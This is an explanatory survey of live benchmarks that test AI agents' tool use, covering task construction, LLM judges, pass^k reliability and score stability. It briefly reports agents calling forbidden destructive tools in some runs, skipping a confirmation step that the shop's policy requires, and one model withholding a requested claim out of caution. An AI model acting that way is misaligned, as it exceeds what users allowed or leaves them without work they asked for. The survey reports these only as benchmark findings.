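# Live benchmarks for AI agents' tool use, and the LLM judges that grade completion and efficiency

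## What do live tool-use benchmarks measure, and why are they needed?

Live tool-use benchmarks test AI agents on practical work, such as booking a trip or returning an order, in settings where the data, the stored records or the task set keeps changing. An agent can finish such work only by calling outside tools, often many times. Older tests of language models came with an answer key, but a key goes out of date when the setting changes, so benchmark builders need other ways to decide whether an agent did the job and worked sensibly. One common way is to have a second language model grade the agent's work.

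The question has become more pressing as agents make more calls to real systems. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, by August 2026 as in January. A company that lets an agent use its booking system wants to know how often the agent acts correctly there, and results on a fixed set of questions are weak evidence of that.

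### Agents, tool calls and paths

Suppose someone asks for the cheapest direct flight from New York to Barcelona on 15 June and wants the travel dates blocked in a calendar. A language model on its own can only write text about this. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. Here it might search for flights and get a list with prices, reserve the cheapest direct one, and create the calendar entry. A tool call is one request to an outside function together with its result, so this task takes three. The agent's path, also called a "trajectory" or "trace", is the ordered record of the calls and results in one attempt.

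The flight search and the calendar probably belong to different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives both a common way to offer their functions to a language model. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a design in which a developer puts data or functions behind an MCP server, and AI applications that follow the standard can connect to it. The server describes each tool and lists the inputs it needs. In a travel example on the MCP documentation's *server concepts* page, the flight-search tool requires a departure city, an arrival city and a date. The standard also makes it practical to give an agent many real tools at once. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) packages 70 servers with 527 tools for 95 everyday tasks.

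An agent's final message is weak evidence that it completed the task. It may say that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this example to distinguish the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, the final state of the environment. It also cautions that a score describes a model together with its harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and passes tool results back to the model, so the same model may score differently in another harness.

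### Four meanings of "dynamic"

Benchmark builders use "live", "dynamic" and "continuous" to describe at least four different properties, and a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate which one it has.

Tasks can require live data. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking, and which bags qualify depends on current prices and stock.

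A task can also change stored state, as when a booking adds a record to an airline's database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this in customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated shopper or traveller and can cancel, exchange or rebook on their behalf. The databases are invented, and every attempt at a task starts from the same records, so the right outcome does not go stale even though the state changes during an attempt. A single benchmark can include both live data and tasks that change state. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which generated tasks from 121 live MCP servers, 88% of tasks read live data and 12% change what a server stores.

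Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) plan to release a new set of tasks for *Claw-Eval-Live* every quarter. They take the 500 most popular add-on skills in ClawHub, a public collection for agents, group them by the kind of work they involve, and write tasks in roughly the same proportions. The tasks and graders stay fixed between releases. *RealClawBench* (2026) takes its tasks from recorded sessions between developers and an agent called OpenClaw. It also uses fixed releases, with later updates.

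"Live" in the last sense means scoring a continuous stream of real use instead of prepared tasks. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that reviews an agent whose job is to find the causes of faults on a large cloud platform. The agent produces hundreds of paths a day, each with several dozen steps, and one language-model call per path is cheap enough to cover all of them. Nobody has labelled the right answers for this daily traffic, so when the reviewing model points to a faulty step, there is no key to check it against. Phan and colleagues' only evidence that its findings on this traffic are plausible is a preliminary manual inspection.

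A benchmark may have only one of these properties. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) call *LiveAgentBench* "live" because it keeps adding new questions from social media and other public sites. They rewrote open-ended questions until each had a single short answer that would not change over time, and they grade answers with a simple text match. Claw-Eval-Live refreshes its tasks and lets agents alter records, but the business services in each release are simulations with fixed contents. Neither benchmark tests how an agent handles current real-world data, such as today's prices.

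### Why answer keys fail

A stored answer goes out of date when the data change. Today's cheapest flight to Barcelona may be sold out tomorrow, and an agent that correctly reports a different one would be marked wrong against yesterday's answer key. Huang and colleagues measured how fast this happens on the open web. They scored one fixed set of agent outputs for all 77 of their tasks three times, each time checking the agents' claims against the current version of the cited pages. The mean score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Because the outputs were identical each time, most of the 7.56-point drop presumably came from changes on the web, which would also have made an answer key written on the first day out of date.

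Reference answers can also be wrong from the start. Annotators reviewed the 750 tasks in Kamiński and colleagues' main comparison and accepted 99% of the questions as valid, but found only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Scoring agents against those answers would have penalised good work on about one task in five.

The other traditional key is a list of expected calls. This suits a test of whether a model can write one correct request, and it breaks down once a task has several valid routes. An agent could look up the Barcelona flight through a comparison service or query the airlines one by one; it could check the calendar before the search or after it. Kamiński and colleagues object that nobody can work out the expected list from the user's request alone, so the list tends to accumulate "required" tools that the task never needed. Anthropic calls checks on the exact order of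 calls "too rigid" and reports a case where a grader was too narrow about the result as well. Its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the intended solution. The grader marked it as a failure. (An expected call can also expire in the plainest way: Mo and colleagues cite a finding that 55.6% of the interfaces in ToolBench, an older public collection, no longer work.)

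Still, fixed answer keys are cheap, they give the same verdict every time, and anyone can see why an agent failed. LiveAgentBench keeps these advantages by leaving out questions whose answers change over time, so it omits many of the questions people ask agents.

### Judges and programmatic checks

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a task and an agent's work and returns a verdict or a score. The method developed in chat grading, where no rule could grade open-ended answers and human raters were slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, from travel writing to algebra, and asked GPT-4, then among the strongest models, which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The study also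 found that some judges favoured the first or the longer answer.

Mo and colleagues applied the idea to tool use. Their judge receives the task, the agent's path, descriptions of the tools and a list of key points, which are intermediate conditions that any success must meet. It returns "success" or "failure". The judge needs no stored answer, and any path that meets the key points can pass. But this task is harder than the one in 2023, which was to predict which chat answer people would prefer. The judge now has to establish facts, such as whether a reservation exists for the right date at the price the agent quoted, from a record that may run to dozens of calls. Success at judging chat is therefore only modest evidence that a model can judge tool use.

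The alternative is a programmatic check, which is code that inspects calls, records or files by a fixed rule, without using a model. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much two different options would save. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of that bottle, refunded to the right credit card, and if its messages contain the two correct amounts. It may read any records in any order. The check is fast and repeatable, but it works only because Yao and colleagues refined the wording of each task until only one final database state was possible. They acknowledge that an agent still passes if it issues the return without first asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy requires.

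Kamiński and colleagues use code more loosely. They record one successful path for each task and extract the effects a correct solution must produce, such as a particular value in a result, and those it must avoid, such as a deletion. A new agent passes if it reproduces the required effects, using any tool on a list of equivalents. Many builders combine code with LLM judges. Claw-Eval-Live uses code wherever the logs and records are sufficient evidence, and a judge only for what depends on meaning, such as the quality of a written summary. Anthropic gives similar advice. Using code for whatever it can measure seems right, since a database comparison gives the same result on every run.

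Both kinds of grader sometimes approve failed work (a false pass) or reject successful work (a false fail). False passes make agents look better than they are, while false fails hide real ability and can penalize an unusual but valid route. A single agreement figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Human annotators agreed with Kamiński and colleagues' code-based grader on 74% of results overall, but on about 95% of the results it had passed, so most of its errors were false fails.

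Raw agreement also misleads when most attempts have the same outcome. Suppose a human and a judge each pass 80 of 100 attempts. Even if the judge assigned its passes at random, the two would agree on about 68 attempts, with both passing 64 and both failing 4. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the human and the judge actually agree on 84 attempts, kappa is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5, so 84% agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Human raters rarely reach 1 with each other either, so the natural comparison for a judge is the kappa between two people grading the same work.

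### Completion, efficiency and reliability

Completion is whether the agent achieved what the task required, and efficiency is whether it used its tool calls well. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) compares two models that solved the same task. Two of GPT-6.1 Sol's 3 steps brought in new evidence, compared with 2 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 15. A completion score treats these attempts as equal, although the second would take longer and cost the user more money. Counting calls is not enough to measure efficiency, because some repeated calls are useful. In one of the paper's examples, an expense audit, an agent wastes effort if it keeps reopening the same files, but not if it takes a second look at a blurred receipt.

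Reliability is whether the agent would succeed again. Yao and colleagues introduced the usual measure, pass^k, which is the share of tasks on which all k independent attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at each task, its chance of three successes in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so its pass^3 is about 51%. A different measure, pass@k, requires only at least one success in k attempts, and the same agent's pass@3 is above 99%. Pass@k is a fair measure for a programmer who can run tests on three drafts and keep the one that works, but a poor one for an airline, whose customers each get one attempt.

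Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task from n attempts with c successes by dividing the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, that is 56 / 120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would overestimate pass^k on average when attempts are few. The benchmark score is the mean of the estimates for all tasks.

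The averaging matters because the worked case assumes an agent with the same chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same single-attempt score but a pass^3 of 80%. Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. In the 2026 results of Kamiński and colleagues, the best pass^3 is 51%, and the strongest models' single-attempt scores are only 7 or 8 points higher. An agent with a 58% chance on every task would have had a pass^3 of about 20%. Most failures in those results recur on the same tasks, so a user can at least learn to anticipate them.

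Pass^k therefore depends on both how capable an agent is and how consistent it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure consistency separately. Their outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time. They also measure how much the agent's path and cost vary between attempts, and how well it copes with tool faults and reworded requests. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little.

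## How are tasks built that put tool use under stress?

An agent can fail a task because the task is hard or because it is broken. If no available tool can book a flight, every agent fails a booking task, and those failures don't measure the agents' ability. Benchmark builders therefore want tasks to require several tool calls, and they want evidence that the tasks can be done. The evidence may be that a person has done the task, that a model judged it possible, or that an agent was recorded completing it.

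### People write the tasks

Mo and colleagues relied on people to build the tasks for LiveMCPBench, but first they had to choose the tools. They started with 5,588 server configurations from a public marketplace and dropped the servers that need an access key, a private code that identifies a registered customer. After a manual quality check, they packaged the remaining 70 servers in one software container so that other laboratories can run the same tools without opening dozens of accounts.

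Six computer science students then created the tasks, three as proposers and three as validators. All six first explored the tools freely. The proposers drew scenarios at random (office work, lifestyle, leisure, finance, travel or shopping) and wrote tasks that someone might really want done, that depend on current information and that require more than one tool. They could ask a language model for ideas. Each proposer then worked through their own tasks with the tools and noted the key points of each. The validators examined the tasks and the recorded calls, merged near-duplicates and removed tasks that fell short, leaving 95 of the 300 candidates.

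A key point should describe one action with a tool, and a reader of the logs should be able to confirm it. One task asks for a PDF report, with a word cloud, on current trends in WeChat Reading, an e-book service. Mo and colleagues print two lists of key points for it, one by a person and one by the model DeepSeek-V3. One list restates the request. The other is presumably the human one, since it lists separate actions: get the trends, make the word cloud, create a Word document, write the report in it, and convert it to PDF. But the user never asked for a Word document. An agent that produces the PDF directly does the job but misses three of the five key points, so its result depends on how lenient the judge is.

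Human authorship still gives strong evidence that a task is solvable, because a person has worked through each one with the tools the agent will get. But writing tasks by hand limits their number, and with 95 tasks, the best score in the 2025 results, 79%, has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The whole set also reflects three students' idea of everyday life. The ban on access keys probably excludes many tasks people would want an assistant to do, such as reading their inbox or paying for a ticket, which an agent can hardly do without credentials.

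### A model works backward from the tools

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a model for most of the task writing in *MCP-Bench*. They connected 28 live servers offering 250 tools in total, in fields from finance to biomedicine, and asked OpenAI's o4-mini to look for chains in which one tool's output supplies the next tool's input. For example, a paper search returns an identifier that a second tool needs to fetch the article. One tool's result can also determine which tool to call next.

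The model then writes a task that an agent can complete only by following such a chain. Under the model's instructions, the task must have "MAXIMUM complexity" but cannot depend on an outside file or website. It must also use concrete values and relative dates such as "next 7 days", which keep it from expiring.

Next, a model rates each task from 1 to 10 for solvability and for usefulness. To pass, a task needs at least a 9 for solvability but only a 5 for usefulness. The rating scale describes a 4 or 5 as "mostly academic exercise", so a solvable task can pass even if it has little practical use. People also inspected the tasks. Of the 104 tasks in the final set, 56 need one server, 30 need two and 18 need three.

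The last step makes the task's wording vague. "Search for recent papers on CRISPR and summarize the key findings" becomes a remark from someone who is giving a talk on gene editing next week and wonders what is new. The model has to remove tool names, platform names and lists, but keep any number a calculation needs. For example, a question about a heat exchanger still includes the inlet and outlet temperatures and the flow rate.

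In one finished task, the user asks for a week-long hiking and camping loop from Denver, with the three closest suitable parks, drive times, campsites, active alerts, a warning for any day with more than a 50% chance of rain, and hotels within 20 km. The agent has to work out that it needs a parks service, a map service and a weather service. Each task also includes ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 made an average of 79 tool calls per task.

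The rewritten tasks did not always comply with the instructions, which forbade platform names and lists. A published task about drug resistance in melanoma still names the ClinVar database and sets out six demands as bullet points.

Vague rewriting also creates a problem for grading, because the judge scores completion against the detailed original, which the agent never saw. If the rewriting dropped or blurred a requirement, the agent still loses marks for missing it. The judge's instructions state that an agent may read the vague version differently and still be right, but they direct the judge to use the detailed version anyway. The evidence that the tasks can be solved is also weaker than in LiveMCPBench, since it consists of a model's rating and a human inspection rather than a worked attempt.

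### A model works forward from a success

Kamiński and colleagues argue that a chain of tool calls that looks correct as written may fail when run. For DynamicMCPBench, an agent therefore makes the tool calls first, and a model writes the task afterwards.

The pipeline first selects a small set of related tools, usually two, four or six, to create one of 15 kinds of difficulty. In a "decoy" task, for instance, a similar tool offers a tempting but wrong shortcut. A model then writes realistic user goals based on what the servers can do, and an explorer agent pursues each goal on the live servers, with a limit of 12 turns. Servers that can change records run in a sandbox, so a mistaken deletion does no harm.

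When the explorer succeeds, a second model from a different model family, the distiller, turns the path into a task. The distiller writes a loosely worded request without tool names and lists the required and forbidden effects. It can also impose a partial order, which fixes the sequence of two effects only if one depends on the other. For example, an agent must look up an order number before canceling that order, but it can run two unrelated searches in either sequence.

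The paper's appendix follows one task through these steps. The user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and asks for the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The explorer made 11 calls, which the distiller reduced to six requirements.

| What the explorer did | What a new agent must do |
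|---|---|
| Fetched ticker information for all three companies in one call | Call the same tool with all three companies |
| Fetched quarterly earnings, one call per company | Call the earnings tool with the period set to quarterly |
| Downloaded one year of prices | Get one year of prices with either of two tools |
| Fetched annual balance sheets, one call per company | Request an annual balance sheet |
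| Fetched annual income statements, one call per company | Request an annual income statement |
| Wrote a closing summary | Include the three company names and the terms "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

The task has no forbidden actions and no required order, because none of the requests depends on another. The method works best on the price requirement, where an agent passes if it gets the same data from a price-history tool, even though the explorer used a download tool.

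Other requirements are more doubtful. The explorer treated annual balance sheets and income statements as necessary for assessing "financial health" and made them a condition of success, although the user did not ask for them. An agent that used quarterly statements would therefore fail. The earnings requirement, as printed, is too loose because it names no company, so a single call about Apple would meet it. The last requirement checks the agent's message for keywords, which seems to conflict with the paper's rule of never grading the final answer.

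The pipeline discards many tasks. In its largest run, Kamiński and colleagues issued 980 goals and recorded 1,014 paths, a total that includes retries. The distiller produced 959 readable tasks, and a quality check accepted 710 of them, or 74%. Typical faults were a request that did not match its own requirements, or a task with a failure built into it. A second check involves no model. It scores the explorer's original path against the new task and rejects the task if even that path fails. (The main text credits this second check with rejecting about a quarter of the tasks. The appendix, which has the counts, attributes the loss to the quality check.)

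Some faulty tasks got through because the pipeline produced them before the second check was in use. When Kamiński and colleagues applied that check to the 750 tasks in their main comparison, it flagged 104. Those tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by all 24 models. Removing them raises every model's pass^3 by about six points and leaves the ranking unchanged. Of the 750 tasks, 31% were not solved by any model, but because some tasks were faulty, that figure should not be attributed entirely to the limits of agents.

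An audit of 100 tasks was more favourable. Of 264 required tool effects, 261 traced to a successful call, and the auditors considered all 261 necessary to the goal. They found 95 tasks valid as written. But the auditors were the benchmark's own builders, who knew what they were checking. Another reader might not agree that the stock comparison needs annual income statements.

Starting from a success also limits the benchmark to goals that some explorer reached within 12 turns. The requirements then tend to follow that explorer's route. Only 15.5% of the required tool effects list more than one acceptable tool, and Kamiński and colleagues did not measure how many valid alternatives the lists omit.

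### Do models do better on tasks from their own family?

A model might have an advantage on tasks written by another model in its family, for example because the two interpret a vague request in the same way. In DynamicMCPBench, models from many families wrote the tasks, and the largest contributor wrote 18% of the full collection. This lets researchers compare a model's pass^3 on its own family's tasks with its pass^3 on the rest.

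Models have an average advantage of only 0.5 points on tasks from their own family, but some models show large gaps in either direction. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 52.2% of its own family's tasks and 24.0% of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on its own family's tasks, at 23.3% against 41.8%, and so did MiniMax-M3, at 24.0% against 43.0%.

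Some of these gaps may be noise, since the published percentages imply that the Claude and MiniMax families wrote only about 30 and 25 of the 750 tasks. The GLM family wrote about 115, so chance probably doesn't explain its gap. That doesn't establish favouritism, because the GLM models may have written easier tasks. Checking whether unrelated models also do unusually well on those tasks would test this.

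Kamiński and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on who wrote the tasks by recalculating each model's score without the tasks written by its own family. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third. The only other changes in rank were two swaps between models with nearly equal scores. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order. The comparison is imperfect because each model is now scored on a slightly different set of tasks, but it is good evidence that authorship did not determine the overall order. Still, a four-point shift like GLM-5.1's is large enough to matter to someone choosing between close competitors.

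MCP-Bench cannot run the same check. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote all the tasks and is also the default judge, so removing its family's tasks would leave none for scoring OpenAI's models. The top three models in the 2025 results, GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, all came from OpenAI. They may well have been the best agents available at the time, but the design can't show whether they led for that reason or because a model from their own family wrote and judged the tasks.

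### Vague wording

MCP-Bench and DynamicMCPBench remove tool names from their tasks so that the agent has to work out which tools it needs. This presumably makes the tasks harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. Wang and colleagues had a detailed and a vague version of every task but gave the agents only the vague one. Testing agents on both versions would have measured the effect directly.

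*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled pairs, which are two versions of a task that differ in a single source of difficulty. In one version of a shopping task, the user says which washing machine to buy; in the other, the agent must find the product details in an email. The researchers check that the two environments otherwise match, so if an agent passes the first version and fails the second, having to find the details in the email is the likely reason. The pilot has only 30 tasks, and only one of its five listed pairs, about choosing a flight seat, isolates an unstated goal as the source of difficulty.

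A flight-cancellation task from the same pilot shows how unstated goals cause failures. The user asks the agent to check the inbox and handle any compensation claims. The agent must confirm that the cancellation is real, find the airline's rules for claims, collect the details those rules require and send the email. Long and colleagues tried two open models. One sent a claim that lacked some of the required information. The other read the rules, concluded that the user had not supplied enough information, and so never sent the claim.

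Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can fail a DynamicMCPBench task by asking a sensible question about an unclear request. Many users would want an agent to ask such questions, so a low score on vaguely worded tasks may partly reflect caution.

### Chain length

The evidence on chain length is much stronger. Kamiński and colleagues measure length as the depth of the chain of dependent tools. Across the 24 models they tested, pass^3 averaged 39% on chains of one or two tools, 23% on three or four, and 13% on five or more.

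In *MCPAgentBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline with a different method. They took existing user queries, matched them to tools and edited them by hand until each had a single correct solution. This gave 178 tasks with simulated tools. Average completion for 11 models fell from 91% on everyday tasks that need one tool to 50% on those that need several. On professional tasks, such as academic research or software engineering, it fell from 86% to 35%.

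Their results also help separate the effect of the number of calls from the effect of making them in sequence. Some tasks need two independent calls, while others need two calls in sequence, where the second may use the result of the first. On everyday tasks, models completed 75% of the independent pairs and 71% of the sequences. On professional tasks, they completed 62% and 48%. Since both types of task need two calls, the sequence itself seems to add difficulty, at least in professional work.

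Longer chains would produce lower scores even if no single step became harder. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently. Its chance of completing a task three times in a row is 0.9³, or 73%, for a one-step task and 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, for a five-step task. This is a drop by a factor of about 3.5, close to the factor of 3 measured in DynamicMCPBench, where scores fell from 39% to 13%. Accumulated ordinary errors could therefore explain most of the decline, without any special weakness in long-range planning.

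Grading may contribute too. DynamicMCPBench requires every listed effect, so a longer task gives the distiller more chances to list an unnecessary one. MCPAgentBench requires the agent's set of calls to match the stored solution exactly, so an agent that makes one extra call fails.

Tasks that span several servers are also difficult, though they tend to be longer too. In DynamicMCPBench, the two hardest categories have scores of about 14% each. One requires the agent to use a particular server when several offer the same tool, and the other requires it to pass one tool's output to another. In MCP-Bench (2025), the effect of adding servers varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.59 on tasks with one server to 0.52 on tasks with two or three, while GPT-5 scored 0.75 on both.

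### Look-alike tools

Each task in Kamiński and colleagues' main comparison offers the tools it needs plus eight distractors, half of which have the same name as a needed tool but belong to another server. In a separate prediction, registered before one experiment, they expected distractors carefully selected for similar names or descriptions to cause at least 15 percentage points more wrong-server calls than random ones. The difference was 0.6 points for both models they tested.

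Varying the proportion of look-alikes made no clear difference to accuracy either. This held across five models and 350 tasks, even when every distractor was a tool of the same name on another server. In the main comparison, agents called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs. They also rarely used forbidden destructive tools, doing so in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available.

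When Liu and colleagues gave three models longer lists of candidate tools, the models' scores fell only slightly on the stricter MCPAgentBench measure, which also requires calls to be in the right order. In both studies, the right tool was always on the list. Adding more decoys to a short list probably does little to make a benchmark harder.

### Hidden tools

Agents did worse when they first had to find their tools. Kamiński and colleagues took 150 of their tasks and hid the necessary tools among the full catalogue of 1,168. A retriever, a search program that compares the request with the tool descriptions, passed the eight closest matches to the agent. Single-attempt success fell by 16 to 23 percentage points for the four models tested. The strongest model, Qwen3.7-Max, fell the most, from 54% to 31%.

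Most of this loss comes from the search. The retriever found all the necessary tools for only 48% of the tasks. Across all search settings, agents made 1,905 attempts at tasks for which a necessary tool was missing, and only one succeeded. The experiment also tested one model, MiniMax-M3, with all 1,168 tool descriptions in view at once. Its success fell by 8 points, compared with 20 points under the eight-tool search, which suggests that unneeded tools do some harm but missing tools do more.

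Agents in LiveMCPBench must search for tools in every task, since they see only the tools that a retriever returns. Mo and colleagues classified the failures of two Claude models from 2025 and attributed half of them to the retriever. In one case, the agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3, and the retriever missed a suitable tool because it was described as extracting audio tracks. Returning one tool per search instead of the default five cut Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 79% to 64%, while returning ten brought no improvement over the default.

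A weak retriever also makes agents look more alike. In the 150-task experiment, the gap between the best and worst model was 16.7 points when the tools were available and 9.3 points when the retriever supplied eight tools. The second comparison is less useful for choosing a model, but it may be more useful for predicting how a complete product will perform if that product uses a similar retriever. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that a pass rate cannot be interpreted unless the benchmark also reports how the agent got its tools.

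## How can scores stay comparable while tools, data and tasks change?

More than half of the interfaces in ToolBench, a 2023 collection, no longer work. An agent tested on it today would probably score lower than the same agent would have in 2023, because many of its calls would fail whatever it did.

StableToolBench, an early remedy published by Guo and colleagues in 2024, put a virtual server between the agent and the real interfaces. The server returned a stored response to a call if it had one; otherwise a language model simulated one. This kept the tests running after the original services had changed or closed, but a simulated response is only a guess at what the real service would have returned. Kamiński and colleagues add that such caches preserve individual calls rather than whole sequences of calls, so two stored responses may be inconsistent with each other.

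Newer benchmarks differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

### A reference run in the same live world

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tools live but uses a fixed plan for reaching each answer. Each of its 101 tasks has a plan that lists the tool calls and their inputs, along with code that extracts the needed facts from the results. OpenAI's o3 drafted the plans. Experts then spent about 120 hours revising them and checked each plan in at least three runs. The average plan has 5.4 calls and the longest has 15.

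At test time, a reference agent (GPT-4.1) and the agent under test start together. The reference agent follows the plan step by step to produce the current correct answer. The agent under test receives only the user's request and a pool of 15 servers, and has up to 30 rounds to finish. An LLM judge then compares the two answers. The agent under test may take different steps as long as it reaches the same answer.

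The runs start together, but each continues at its own pace. In one task, the user wants the view count of each of five YouTube videos, divided by that video's length in minutes. The reference agent needs two calls to get the counts. An agent that explores first may read them minutes later, when they are higher, and the judge has to accept the small difference. The method therefore suits data that change over hours or days better than data that change by the second.

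It also depends on the plans being right. In the same task, the user asks for the first five results for "AI-generated art tools", but the search query in the published plan is "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that searched for the user's own phrase would probably collect different videos and fail.

A fresh reference keeps the answer current, but the task's difficulty can still change. Another task is to list every Airbnb property within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena, priced at $150 to $160 for a night about two months away. There might be one such property today and twenty next week. Two agents tested on different days would then have different amounts of work, even if the judge graded both correctly. GPT-5 led the 2025 results with 58%, but to compare it fairly with a newer model, testers would have to run GPT-5 again alongside that model.

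The reference can be simpler when code can compute the answer. In *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026) write a Python function for each question, such as how large last week's audiences were, and run it on the live database while the agent works. No model has to follow a plan, and if an interface changes, the function fails with a visible error. In a study with 53 comparable cases, an LLM judge's verdicts correlated better with experts' verdicts when the reference was code (0.43) than when it was a plain-language description (0.33). But the study used a synthetic database, and the agent had to identify a goal and find the right datasets. Those answers probably change less than weekly audience figures, so the study only weakly tests the method's main advantage, which is keeping the reference current as data change.

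### Replaying a recorded world

Kamiński and colleagues instead freeze the tool results, so all 24 models are tested against the same stored data, and a model tested a year later would be too. During a DynamicMCPBench test, the agent never reaches the live servers. When it makes a call, the system looks for a similar call in the path recorded for that task and returns the stored result. The inputs don't have to be identical; the similarity threshold is 0.75, where 1 is an exact match. This allows for harmless differences in wording, but an agent could also get the right data after a slightly wrong request.

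During replay, a call with no counterpart in the explorer's recording returns an error, so a valid but new approach counts as a failure. This removes some of the flexibility in the task requirements. In the stock comparison task, for example, the requirements accept two tools for the price history, but the explorer used only one. By the paper's account of replay, a call to the other would return an error, so accepting it seems to help only in the framework's live mode, which the leaderboard does not use.

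Kamiński and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds. When annotators reviewed one model's results that had been scored as failures, they judged the work successful in 230 of 461 reviews. Unrecorded routes may explain some of these disagreements.

Recordings also go out of date. To measure how fast, Kamiński and colleagues reran 246 recorded paths on the live servers, without a model, and compared the results with the originals. Only 33% of the 938 calls that completed returned an identical result. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Failures with a clear cause, such as a changed interface, made up 0.4%. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those tools were permanently broken, the failure share would be 26%. Even then, changed data would be a more common problem on these servers than broken tools.

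Developer tools returned identical results 90% of the time, compared with 25% for government statistics and 19% for science and health sources. Scoring agents on the live servers would therefore affect scores on some kinds of task much more than others.

A task can remain valid even when its results change. Share prices move every day, but most of the requirements in the stock comparison concern which data the agent requests, and those still hold. The rerun, which the paper calls a refresh, is meant to flag tasks whose required effects no longer occur. It skips servers that can change records, so it doesn't check the 12% of tasks that change stored state.

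### Dated releases built from current demand

A recording keeps old tasks usable, but people may stop caring about those tasks. Li and colleagues address this with Claw-Eval-Live's quarterly releases.

The pipeline starts with a dated list of the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub. A skill's name doesn't define a task, so the second step groups the skills into patterns of work by what the user wants, what the agent has to change and where it works. According to the project's website, there are 33 patterns in six broad families.

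In the third step, each family f receives a weight:

w_f = (sum of r_p over the patterns in family f) / (sum of r_p over all patterns)

Here r_p is the normalised popularity of pattern p. A family whose patterns account for a quarter of the total popularity gets a weight of 0.25. The largest family on the website is workspace repair (fixing files and software on a computer), at 27.4%. Document transformation has 22.3% and communication only 7%.

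The weights determine how many task ideas, or seeds, each family gets in the fourth step. Each seed leads to complete candidate tasks, with a prompt, tools, fixed data and a grader. Pilot runs then remove candidates that don't run reliably or that produce too little variation in scores. This leaves 157 candidates. (The website has 178, presumably before screening.)

In the last step, Li and colleagues choose 105 of the 157 tasks by solving an optimisation problem. They take a ranking of the top models from the pilot runs and give each task one point for every pair of models in which the higher-ranked model scored at least as well as the lower-ranked one. With five models, a task can earn up to ten points. The solver chooses the 105 tasks with the highest total, but it must include at least one task from each of the 22 finer task families and exclude tasks that all pilot models passed or all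 failed.

Demand has little influence on this last step because it doesn't use the family weights. Workspace repair accounts for 27% of demand but only 18 of the 105 tasks (17%). The two categories may not match exactly, but one plausible reason for the gap is that most models do very well on repair tasks, which makes them more likely to fail the screening.

### A ranking that helps choose its own tasks

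The optimisation also weakens the final ranking as independent evidence, because it gives fewer points to tasks on which a lower-ranked model beats a higher-ranked one. Those tasks might show that the pilot ranking is wrong.

Suppose two pilot models are equally good. Across the 157 candidates, each beats the other on 40 tasks, and they tie on 77. If the solver optimised for this pair alone, it could fill all 105 places from the 117 tasks on which the higher-ranked model won or tied. That model would then win at least 28 tasks in the release and lose none, despite being no better than the other. The real solver adds up many pairs, and a task that supports the ranking of one pair may contradict that of another, so the bias for any single pair should be much smaller, though it always favours the pilot ranking.

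Ties earn full points too, so the formula rewards tasks that don't contradict the ranking, even if they don't separate the models. All 13 models in the published results passed 19 of the chosen tasks, and all 13 failed another 27, so only 59 tasks affect the order of the models by pass rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pilot runs having used a more lenient pass rule than the leaderboard.

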